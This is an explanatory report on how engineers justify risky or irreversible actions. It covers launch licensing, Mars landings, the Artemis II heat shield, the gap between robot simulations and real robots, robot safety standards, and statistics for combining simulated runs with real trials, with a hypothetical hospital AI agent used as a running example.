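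The FAA licensed the first full Starship launch, in April 2023, even though Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had publicly put the chance of reaching orbit at about 50%. The rocket lost control, and after the abort explosives fired, it tumbled for about 40 seconds before breaking up. The engines had also smashed the concrete launch pad and thrown pieces of it over a wide area. The engineers had been wrong about both the explosives and the pad, but nobody was hurt, mainly because the area around the pad had been evacuated and the rocket came down in the sea.

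When approval depends on limiting harm, engineers have to predict how debris would fall, where people would be and whether the abort system would work, instead of how reliable a new rocket is. These predictions are usually easier to check, because engineers can study debris from earlier accidents and test explosives on the ground. The safety argument could still contain a mistake that its own calculations would not reveal.

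The limits apply to each launch separately, and the number of launches is growing. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If each one carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected number of public casualties would be one a year. The FAA has also dropped a rolling limit on the risk that debris poses to aircraft, according to Head (2026) in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*.

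The FAA has also proposed letting companies switch off the abort system for one phase of a flight and turn it back on for a later one (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). Companies could do this only in phases where an abort would not materially reduce the risk and nothing especially hazardous, such as stage separation, happens. The proposal was open for comment until 9 December 2026. It deserves closer scrutiny than a change in how companies estimate reliability would, because a new rocket's licence depends mostly on its safeguards.

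An offline copy of the old database would limit the harm from a failure at the hospital, much as an empty hazard area does for a launch. If the copy were complete and tested, the managers could allow the deletion without first knowing how often the agent fails, although no copy can undo harm to a patient.

### How engineers rehearsed Curiosity's landing in pieces

A failed landing on Mars endangers only the spacecraft. But engineers usually have just one spacecraft to land, and moving people out of the way doesn't protect it, so they have to rely much more on the prediction that the landing will work.

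NASA's Curiosity rover reached Mars in August 2012. It weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. A heat shield slowed the capsule, then a parachute opened at about 1.7 times the speed of sound. Near the ground, a platform with eight rocket engines lowered the rover on nylon cords, cut them and flew away. The descent took about seven minutes, and a radio signal needed about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so no one could intervene.

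Engineers could not rehearse the whole Mars landing on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air is far thicker, so they tested the parts. They inflated the parachute in a very large wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, fired the engines on stands and practised lowering a test rover on its cords.

A computer simulation then joined the parts into a complete descent. Engineers ran it thousands of times, slightly varying the winds, air density, parachute drag and other conditions. They used tests and earlier missions to estimate how far each value might reasonably vary. They could count the bad landings, find the combinations of conditions that caused them and change the design. The real rover landed safely, about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target.

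Some of the evidence was indirect. The air in the wind tunnel moved much more slowly than sound, so NASA relied partly on tests from before the 1976 Viking landings to predict how the parachute would behave at supersonic speed. In 2014 and 2015, two larger experimental parachutes tore in supersonic tests, and engineers began to doubt that slow inflation was a good guide to fast inflation. Curiosity's success had not removed the doubt, because engineers could not tell from one surviving parachute how close it had come to tearing. Before landing the Perseverance rover in 2021, they used rockets to test parachutes high in Earth's atmosphere, where the air is about as thin as on Mars.

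### Why Schiaparelli switched off its engines too early

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli, a lander it had built largely to practise landing on Mars. ESA too had simulated the descent beforehand.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung much faster than the simulations had predicted. A sensor measuring its rotation rate stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than engineers had expected. The software treated that reading as the true rate and kept adding it up to estimate the lander's orientation. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

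The error caused the crash once the radar switched on. The lander calculated its height by multiplying the distance the radar measured by the cosine of its estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres, for example, would give a height of −3.9 kilometres. Because the calculated height was below ground level, the software released the parachute and fired the braking engines for only three seconds instead of about thirty, and the lander fell more than 3 kilometres.

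When ESA's engineers later fed the faulty sensor data into a simulation of the control system, it produced the same negative height, but nobody had simulated the conditions that caused the error before the landing. Thousands more runs would not have helped if they all assumed the same gentle swinging. ESA's inquiry blamed the modelling of the parachute's motion, but it also criticised the design for being too fragile. A simple check that a lander still high in the air can't be below ground might have saved it, and such a check can work even when nobody has predicted the particular fault.

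Schiaparelli sent data during its descent, so engineers could find the cause of its crash within months. It is sensible to require any system to send data during a first action that might fail. The hospital's agent should likewise record each step in a log it can't delete.

### Flying a crew behind a damaged design

NASA faced a harder decision over Artemis II, its first flight to carry people around the Moon since 1972. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the Orion capsule returned safely, but chunks of charred material broke away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. The shield's material, Avcoat, is supposed to wear away gradually, and NASA's models had not predicted that it would come off in chunks.

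The investigation took about two years. Engineers cut roughly 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests in several laboratories. They concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and cracked it. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent. Between the two dips, the outside of the shield heated more slowly and formed less of the porous char that would have let gas escape, while the hot material inside kept producing gas.

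Tests before the flight had missed the problem because they were too severe. They had heated the samples faster than the flight did, which produced enough porous char to release the gas. Harsher tests are therefore not always more cautious, though engineers often assume they are.

The Artemis II capsule already had a shield of the same basic design, and its Avcoat was, if anything, less porous. Replacing the shield or flying another uncrewed mission would have caused a long delay. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and change the return path, so that Orion would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. Once the crew were on their way to the Moon, they would have to re-enter the atmosphere with that shield.

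Charles Camarda, a heat shield expert and former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after the *Columbia* accident, strongly disagreed. He argued that NASA still could not predict where cracks would start or how they would grow, and that it was repeating the reasoning that had led to the loss of *Columbia*. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited him and other outsiders to question the engineers, but Camarda was not persuaded. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had serious reservations about the shield but accepted the decision to fly.

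NASA's evidence was better than the evidence about *Columbia*'s wing. Its engineers had reproduced the damage in a laboratory and explained how it happened, whereas Crater's users had extrapolated from much smaller debris. Camarda still had a point, because explaining past cracks does not show how large the next ones will be. NASA's best answer was a separate study of what would happen if whole blocks of Avcoat came off. Engineers heated the structure underneath and concluded that it would hold long enough to protect the crew. That conclusion relied on its own tests and models, but it did not depend on predicting the cracks correctly, much as a launch licence need not depend on predicting the rocket's reliability.

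Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and its four astronauts landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April. Their safe return alone does little to settle the argument, because they would probably have survived even if the chance of disaster had been one in ten. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence. NASA's first inspections found that it had lost much less material than the Artemis I shield, which is consistent with ground tests and supports NASA's explanation of the cracking. NASA plans to make later shields from more porous Avcoat, so the next crew will rely partly on evidence from a different kind of shield.

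## How well do robot simulations predict real performance?

A failed test of a robot arm usually does far less damage than a failed spaceflight, so researchers can run many paired trials, in simulation and on the real machine. These trials show the sim-to-real gap more directly than spaceflight can. Most of them compare policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" into movements.

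### Where the gap comes from

Contact is probably the hardest thing to simulate. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid, replace their exact surfaces with simpler shapes, and check these shapes for contact only at separate moments, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains. A real fingertip squashes, sticks and slips. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes simplifying this behavior as a compromise that keeps the amount of computation reasonable. A walking robot has the same problem at every step, and a small error in simulating how its foot slips can end in a fall.

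Contact errors can distort a policy's test score even within the simulation. When two simulated objects overlap slightly, the simulator may throw them apart with unrealistic force. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined such ejections in five simulated tasks. Depending on how the affected runs would have ended without the fault, one policy's success rate could have been anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%, and another's from 86% to 96%. Because these ranges overlap, the fault alone could determine which policy looked better.

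Simulators often leave out motor delay and the slack in gears. Many also give the policy an object's exact position, which a real robot has to work out from noisy images taken through an imperfect lens. Real equipment also varies between copies and changes over time. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) mentions motors set slightly differently on copies of the same cheap arm, and a test programme in which the objects wore down.

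The simulator's definition of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that pushes a part into a hole to the right depth. The simulator counts this as a success, but the part would not hold in a real fixture.

Engineers can find some of these errors by sending identical commands to the simulated and the real robot. If the two arms move differently, the simulated motors or physics are wrong. If they move alike but the robot reaches for the wrong place when the policy controls it, the camera images are a more likely cause.

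### Domain randomisation

Nobody can measure every friction value in advance, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which means training a policy in thousands of versions of a simulation, each with different friction, weights, delays, lighting or camera positions. A policy that relied on one exact friction value would fail in most versions, so the training favours movements that work across the whole range. Because the versions vary so much, the real world has a fair chance of resembling at least some of them.

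In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, and in 20% when it took the maximum of 26. The skill transferred impressively from simulation, but not reliably enough to depend on any single attempt.

A policy can score well across many versions of a simulation and still fail on a particular robot. Suppose it succeeds in 95% of the versions and fails in the 5% where the gripper is most slippery. If the real gripper is that slippery, the policy will fail nearly every time, and the only way to find out beforehand is to measure the gripper. The versions may also all leave out something that matters, such as a cable that drags on the arm.

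Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, varied the objects that a two-armed robot practised with in simulation. On a task that involved throwing away trash, they added zero, one, three or nine variants of the original objects:

| Extra variants in training | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |
| 9 | 97% | 28% |

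The variety clearly improved the real robot's performance, though not steadily. The simulated score barely changed, so readers could not use it to tell a policy that never worked on the real robot from one that worked almost half the time.

### A perfect ranking with every failure rate wrong

Researchers who compare simulation with reality mostly report two measures. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders policies. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. MMRV is the average of these values across all policies, so it is 0 if the simulator ranks them all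 correctly.

Neither measure shows whether the rates themselves are right. In this invented example, both are perfect:

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 3% | 30% |
| D | 4% | 40% |

Here r is 1 and MMRV is 0, but every simulated failure rate is ten times too low. A buyer who used the simulation to pick the best of the four robots would correctly choose A. But a manager who used it to approve any robot that fails less than 5% of the time would approve all four, although none of them meets that standard in reality. The decision to permit an irreversible action is like the manager's, because it depends on how often the action fails and not only on which candidate is best.

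### What paired trials have found

SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two common kinds of robot, popularized comparing how policies perform in simulation and on real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one and placed photographs of the real background behind it. They ran about 1,500 trials. For six policies on one of the robots, the correlation between simulated and real success rates (r) averaged 0.924, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which is lower when simulation ranks policies more accurately, averaged 0.056.

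The researchers also averaged the results over many randomised scenes, and r fell to 0.778. Randomisation can therefore be good for training a policy but bad for measuring one. Small visual details mattered a good deal. One policy never succeeded with the original colouring of the simulated arm, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with corrected colouring. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, they confirmed that this policy was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another one.

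Li and colleagues said they were trying to rank policies rather than reproduce real behaviour exactly. Later tests suggest that even the ranking depends on the setup. In *AutoEval* (2025), one policy did very badly in SIMPLER at putting a toy eggplant in a sink, but very well on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies on nine tasks, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real results, which considers only the order, averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER and, for two other simulators, 0.575 (VLA-Arena) and 0.70 (REALM).

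These averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the right order when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its correlation was zero when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five real runs. Still, a good correlation in one comparison is weak evidence about a new set of tasks, much as Crater's tests with small debris were about a large block of foam.

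Hickok's study shows the difference between ranking and rates especially clearly. Hickok took five policies that had no training data from the real setup, one of them a language model that writes code and leaves the grasping to another policy. Each attempted the same 45 arrangements of household objects in simulation and on a real arm:

| Policy | Successes in simulation, out of 45 | Successes in reality, out of 45 |
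|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The order is the same in simulation and on the real arm, and the correlation (r) is 0.90. But of the 126 runs that succeeded in simulation, 57 failed on the real arm, while only ten runs failed in simulation and succeeded on the arm. The simulator therefore missed 57 of the 146 real failures, and this kind of error creates false confidence. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robots knocked it out of place.

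Hickok's recommendation to read simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones seems sensible for this simulator, but it would be a mistake to apply it to others. Ranawaka and colleagues also tested policies trained on real data in their simulator, and the simulated rates were often lower than the real ones. Three policies stacked dishes in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials, but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. When the task was putting a marker in a cup, the same simulator came within eight percentage points of the real rate for all five policies. Across seven tasks, with 25 runs per policy, the correlation (r) between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.911. It was still 0.883 for dish stacking, despite the large errors in the simulated rates.

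*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports a similar result for two policies. The simulator correctly predicted which policy would perform better in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that a simulator can rank policies, at least for conditions close to those already tested, but much less evidence that it gives true failure rates. No standard correction exists for those rates because the size and direction of the error change with the simulator, the task and the policy. Even the rankings rest on small numbers. With five policies, the 95% interval for Hickok's MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169. It is also easier to rank policies whose real success rates range from 16% to 64% than good policies that differ by a point or two.

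Many robot systems have no paired trials. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), most results for AI agents that control robots by writing code come from simulation alone. Statistical methods can combine many simulated runs with a few paired trials, but they help only if simulated outcomes predict real ones reasonably well.

### Testing a robot inside a generated video

Building a simulated scene by hand can take months. Some researchers now instead use a world model, an AI model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The policy uses the generated images to choose the robot's next movement, the world model generates the result, and this repeats until the task ends. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

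*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early test, found that evaluating policies in a world model preserved their real-world ranking. The model generated convincing arm movements but reproduced the objects the arm touched less accurately.

Later that year, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions well, but the success rates it predicted were too low. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

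Other world models, including both tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), make tasks look too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a reason for this in earlier models, which sometimes showed the robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the paper measured this error against a conventional simulator, so the result provides little evidence about real robots.

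*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, with r = 0.983 for six policies on 90 sessions each. This was probably an easier test, because the model received the policy's whole sequence of actions in advance and did not have to generate images for the policy to react to. If the robot tries again, for instance, the actions themselves suggest that the first attempt failed.

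In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models to find out what makes one a good judge of robot performance. They used 324,000 short segments, joined into complete attempts of about 20 to 30 segments each, so the effective sample is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. The best judges kept following the robot's commands accurately over a long run, which mattered more than realistic images. That makes sense, because a blurry video that correctly shows the cup staying on the table after the gripper misses it is more useful than a beautiful one that shows the cup rising anyway.

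The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that encounters new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. This is a serious limitation for judging a first action, which is likely to involve new situations.

### Rare and dangerous failures

These experiments reveal very little about failures that happen once in a thousand runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that it takes about 100 real runs to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points. A robot that fails once in a hundred attempts would most likely complete 25 runs without a failure, and so would one that fails once in a thousand.

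Success scores also don't measure safety. A robot that gives up and one that hits somebody's hand may both score zero, and a robot can do what it was told and still cause damage. Choromanski and colleagues looked for unsafe behavior by adding hazards to images of a scene and letting the policy act in the generated video. In the video, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop, and touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" They then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

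Searching for hazards seems to be one of the best uses of simulation, because engineers can check each hazard they find. A search that finds nothing is much less informative, because it covers only the scenes somebody thought to generate, and a model that shows failed grasps as successes could hide the failure engineers are looking for. Engineers also can't tell from the hazards they find how often the robot would hurt a person in ordinary use.

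### What robot safety rules require

Robot safety standards mostly limit the harm a robot can do, rather than relying on predictions of how its policy will behave. The rules for rocket launches take a similar approach.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was updated in 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for companies that install robots in a workplace (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*). The first part excludes many other machines, including medical, military and household robots (ISO, 2025).

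Some industrial arms work beside people without a fence. The second part limits the force and pressure of any contact, and distinguishes between clamping a hand and briefly pushing it, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. Engineers can use a calculation to choose a safe speed. An ISO specification from 2016, which the new edition largely absorbs, treats a brief collision as two masses and a spring:

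v = F ÷ √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the body part and the moving robot. For a hand, the 2016 figures are a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, the speed limit is about 1.4 metres per second.

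The formula ignores the shape of the tool. A sharp corner can exceed the pressure limit even when the total force is acceptable, so calculation guides the design and installers normally confirm it by pressing or striking a measuring device with the finished robot. ISO's *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (2023) covers the instruments, the places to measure and the method. Simulators handle contact worst, so this seems the right place to insist on measuring. A force limit also protects a person's hand whichever policy controls the arm, though it would not protect the laptop.

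Walking robots don't fit these rules well. A robot arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safer when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot may fall on that person. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO's planned standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in 2026. Until it is finished, no agreed international standard specifies how much a manufacturer can rely on simulated falls and how much it must test physically.

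In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It is partly a response to new risks from autonomous mobile machines and AI, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Manufacturers can support their safety claims with design calculations as well as tests. Unlike the rules for driverless cars, the regulation has no general ban on simulation-only evidence, but it does require some physical tests. For example, every lifting machine must pass load tests before its first use, even if the manufacturer has already tested others of the same design. Load tests can reveal a bad weld in a particular machine, which calculations based on the design can't.

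The requirements for AI are less settled. An EU law of 2026 amended the Machinery Regulation, and in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, Intertek expects the safety duties for AI in machinery to come through delegated acts, detailed rules that the European Commission adopts later. Intertek sells certification services, so it has an interest in telling manufacturers to prepare early. But manufacturers do face uncertainty, because those rules could affect how much simulated evidence they can use for an AI system that detects people and stops the machine.

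## How many simulated runs are worth one real trial?

Robots fail often enough that researchers can count their failures. But someone approving an irreversible action may have seen only successes, such as the hospital's thousand clean runs in the mock-up, and a record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. If a particular value of p makes that chance smaller than 5%, statisticians exclude the value with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate they can't exclude is the solution of:

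(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 333 after a thousand clean runs. It takes three million clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases that matter. If the hospital's agent moved the same invented patients in all thousand runs, those runs count for closer to one trial than a thousand.

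What counts as a trial also matters. If the agent moves 500 real records without an error, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate per record. In a hospital with 200,000 records, that would still allow up to 1,200 damaged ones. If all 500 came from the same ward, they probably share formats and note-taking habits, so 0.6% is too low a limit for the rest of the hospital.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. One calculation uses a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour,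 according to the report as quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018).

It takes much more driving to show that the cars are better than human drivers, because the test must separate two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50% and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It criticises all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but Kalra and Paddock seem right that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

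Software engineers had met the same problem earlier. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that people often wanted more reliability from critical software than anyone could demonstrate. They were responding to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years.

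According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronics (IEC 61508) highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding class, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding the simulator's error

Simulation seems to offer a way out, since a computer can run millions of trials overnight. But those trials measure how often the system fails in the simulator. A real failure happens either in a case that the simulator would also fail or in one that it would pass, so:

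real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + chance that a case passes in simulation and fails in reality

Hickok's robot trials offer a check on this. The robots failed 44% of the simulated runs, and in another 25% of the paired runs, they succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. These add up to 69%, slightly more than the real failure rate of 65%, because a few runs failed only in simulation.

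Suppose engineers run a million simulations without a failure. The rule of three limits the first term to 0.0003%. They also run 300 paired trials and find no disagreement, which limits the second term to 1%. The combined limit is 1.0003%, almost all of it from the paired trials. Another billion simulated runs would lower it by less than 0.0003 percentage points.

The engineers could have reached the 1% bound without the simulator. If it never reported a failure and never disagreed with reality, then all 300 real trials must have succeeded, and 300 real successes are enough to limit the failure rate to 1%. Using the simulator also weakened the claim slightly. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

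As evidence of a low failure rate, a million clean simulated runs plus 300 clean pairs are worth no more than 300 clean real trials. The simulations may still have been worth running, because they could have exposed faults for the engineers to fix.

### When simulation reduces the number of real trials

Simulation can help more when results vary from case to case and the simulator predicts which cases will go badly. Suppose engineers drive a car through 100 real junctions and it stays an average of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle. The simulated average is 9 metres for the same 100 junctions but 8 metres for 10,000 junctions. The 100 junctions were apparently easier than usual, so the engineers lower their estimate of the real average from 10 metres to 9.

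Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. A constant error, such as always putting other vehicles a metre too close, does no harm because it is in both simulated averages and cancels out.

What matters is the correlation, r, between the real and simulated results of the same test. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, proved a formula for the benefit. With n paired trials and k extra simulated ones, and the best choice of how strongly to correct, each real trial is worth:

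1 ÷ (1 − r² × k/(k + n))

As k grows, this approaches 1/(1 − r²), which is the most that any number of simulated runs can add:

| Correlation between paired results | Most that each real trial can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

With 100 paired trials and a correlation of 0.5, an infinite number of simulated runs is worth only 33 more real trials.

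This formula needs the correlation between simulated and real results across individual tests of one policy. Robot researchers usually report how well a simulator predicts the average scores of different policies, so it is easy to use the wrong correlation. In Hickok's study, the correlation across the 225 individual runs was about 0.46, which makes each real trial worth less than 1.3 trials without simulation. The correlation across the five policies was 0.90, which would seem to make each worth more than five. The correlation for a single policy may well be lower than 0.46, because some of the 0.46 comes from differences between good and bad policies.

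Luo and colleagues used a very good simulator and a very poor one. The good one rebuilt real drives from a car's recordings. At intersections, the real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining 138 paired drives with 781 extra simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as one from about 807 real drives, so each extra simulated drive was worth about 0.86 of a real one.

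The poor simulator modeled a four-legged robot. The tests measured how closely the robot followed commands to move at a given speed, and the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. With 200 paired tests, another 400 simulated tests were worth less than one real test.

They then used 50 of the paired tests to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 tests could no longer be used in the estimate. The variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, fell by only about 6%. Luo and colleagues equate the benefit to running 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the tests used for training.

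In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method, SureSim, on a robot arm. SureSim averages the simulated scores over many objects, then corrects that average by the mean difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. They tested one policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate by giving it other objects. They gave partial credit for attempts such as a good grasp followed by a bad release.

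To improve the correlation, the researchers ran each simulated test from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores. This makes sense because a centimetre can decide whether a gripper catches an object. With 60 paired trials, they got these results:

| Policy and test | Correlation | Most that the formula allows | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.72 | 52% | Just over 25% |
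| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | Just over 20% |
| General policy, the three easier positions | −0.05 | Almost nothing | None |

SureSim saves fewer real trials than the formula allows, partly because it subtracts the whole simulated score instead of the best fraction of it, and partly because its intervals must be wider to remain valid for small samples. Badithela and colleagues warn that Sim2Val's intervals can be too narrow when there are few paired trials, because it estimates the variance from those same trials. When they checked intervals of this kind, the intervals missed the true value more often as simulations were added. For an irreversible decision, SureSim's wider intervals seem worth the extra trials.

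The last row of the table matters most for irreversible actions. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the robot did well almost everywhere, so the simulator had little variation left to predict. A system reliable enough for an irreversible action should also do well almost everywhere. If it passes every paired trial, neither the simulated nor the real results vary, and the correlation between them can't be calculated. Luo and colleagues also note that their method estimates averages and doesn't cover rare, extreme outcomes. Control variates are therefore good for measuring how closely a car passes other vehicles, but they can do little to show that it crashes less than once in a million trips.

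### Letting simulators place the bets

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) introduces a way to use simulators without pairing each real trial with a simulated one. Imagine a gambler who wants to disprove the claim that a robot fails 10% of the time. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on each real trial before it happens, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. At those odds, a 9p bet on success would win 1p.

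If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 5%, whatever the betting strategy. If the gambler reaches £20, the researchers reject the claim with 95% confidence. They test every possible failure rate this way at the same time. The rates they have not rejected form the certificate, an interval that should contain the true rate.

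The size of the gambler's bet depends on the simulators' predictions. Each simulator predicts the robot's average result and how much the results will vary. The algorithm combines these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the real outcomes well so far. If the simulators predict very few failures, the gambler bets heavily on success.

If the simulator wrongly predicts frequent failures, the gambler bets on failure and loses money each time the robot succeeds, so the certificate fails to rule out high failure rates. It is then too wide to be much use, but it is still valid because only real outcomes settle the bets. Researchers can also check the certificate after every trial and stop whenever they like.

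This is a safer way to use a doubtful simulator than adding its results to the real ones. Still, when every trial succeeds, it needs about as many real trials as the rule of three, or more. A gambler who always bets all the money on success multiplies it by 1/0.9 each time, and reaches £20 after 29 successes. The rule of three gives 30 trials for a 10% failure rate, and the difference comes from rounding. No simulator can reduce the number of successes needed, because the gambler can't bet more than all the money. A gambler who bets half the money each time needs 56 successes but would still have money left after a failure.

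Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and three robots: a humanoid following commands, a wheeled robot with an arm locating a target, and a four-legged robot withstanding a blow from a pendulum. The method's certificates were on average 51.6% narrower than those of the comparison methods. The reduction was smaller when there were few real trials, at 32% with at most 30 trials and 10% with at most 10.

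Some of the improvement comes from comparing the method with weak alternatives. After 30 clean trials, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard methods they discuss, gives an upper bound of about 25% on the failure rate, whereas the rule of three gives 10%. For two of the robots, the "simulators" were only lists of plausible averages and spreads, with no model of the robot. The method still did well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from betting sensibly rather than from knowledge of the particular robot.

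### Certifying a new policy from an old one's records

All these methods need real trials of the system itself. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids this by using the records of an older policy that is already working safely. Engineers train a new policy in simulation, then use the old policy's real records to estimate how much harm the new one would do. They deploy the new policy only if the estimate is low enough.

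The estimate works by reweighting the records. Suppose the hospital already has a cautious agent that handles unclear records. It asks a clinician about 80% of them and converts the other 20% itself, choosing at random. Errors follow in 0.1% of the cases where it asks and 1% of those where it doesn't. A new agent would ask only 40% of the time:

| Action | Old agent | New agent | Weight (new ÷ old) | Error rate |
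|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clinician | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Convert without asking | 20% | 60% | 3 | 1% |

The old agent's overall error rate is 0.28%. To predict the new agent's error rate, the engineers count each case where the old agent asked as half a case and each unassisted conversion as three cases. They get a predicted rate of 0.64% without letting the new agent act on any record.

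When a task involves several decisions, the engineers multiply the weights. Ten decisions with a weight of 3 each give a total of 59,049, so one record could outweigh thousands of others. Tangri and Calliess address this by training the new policy to stay close to the old one and by capping the total weight, at about 2.7 in their experiments. The cap can hide some of the harm the new policy would do, so they measure how much of the total weight remains after capping. Their guarantee assumes that all of it remains.

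The test uses bets like Chen and Weng's to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's average harm. Engineers can check it as records arrive and deploy the policy as soon as the limit falls below the permitted level.

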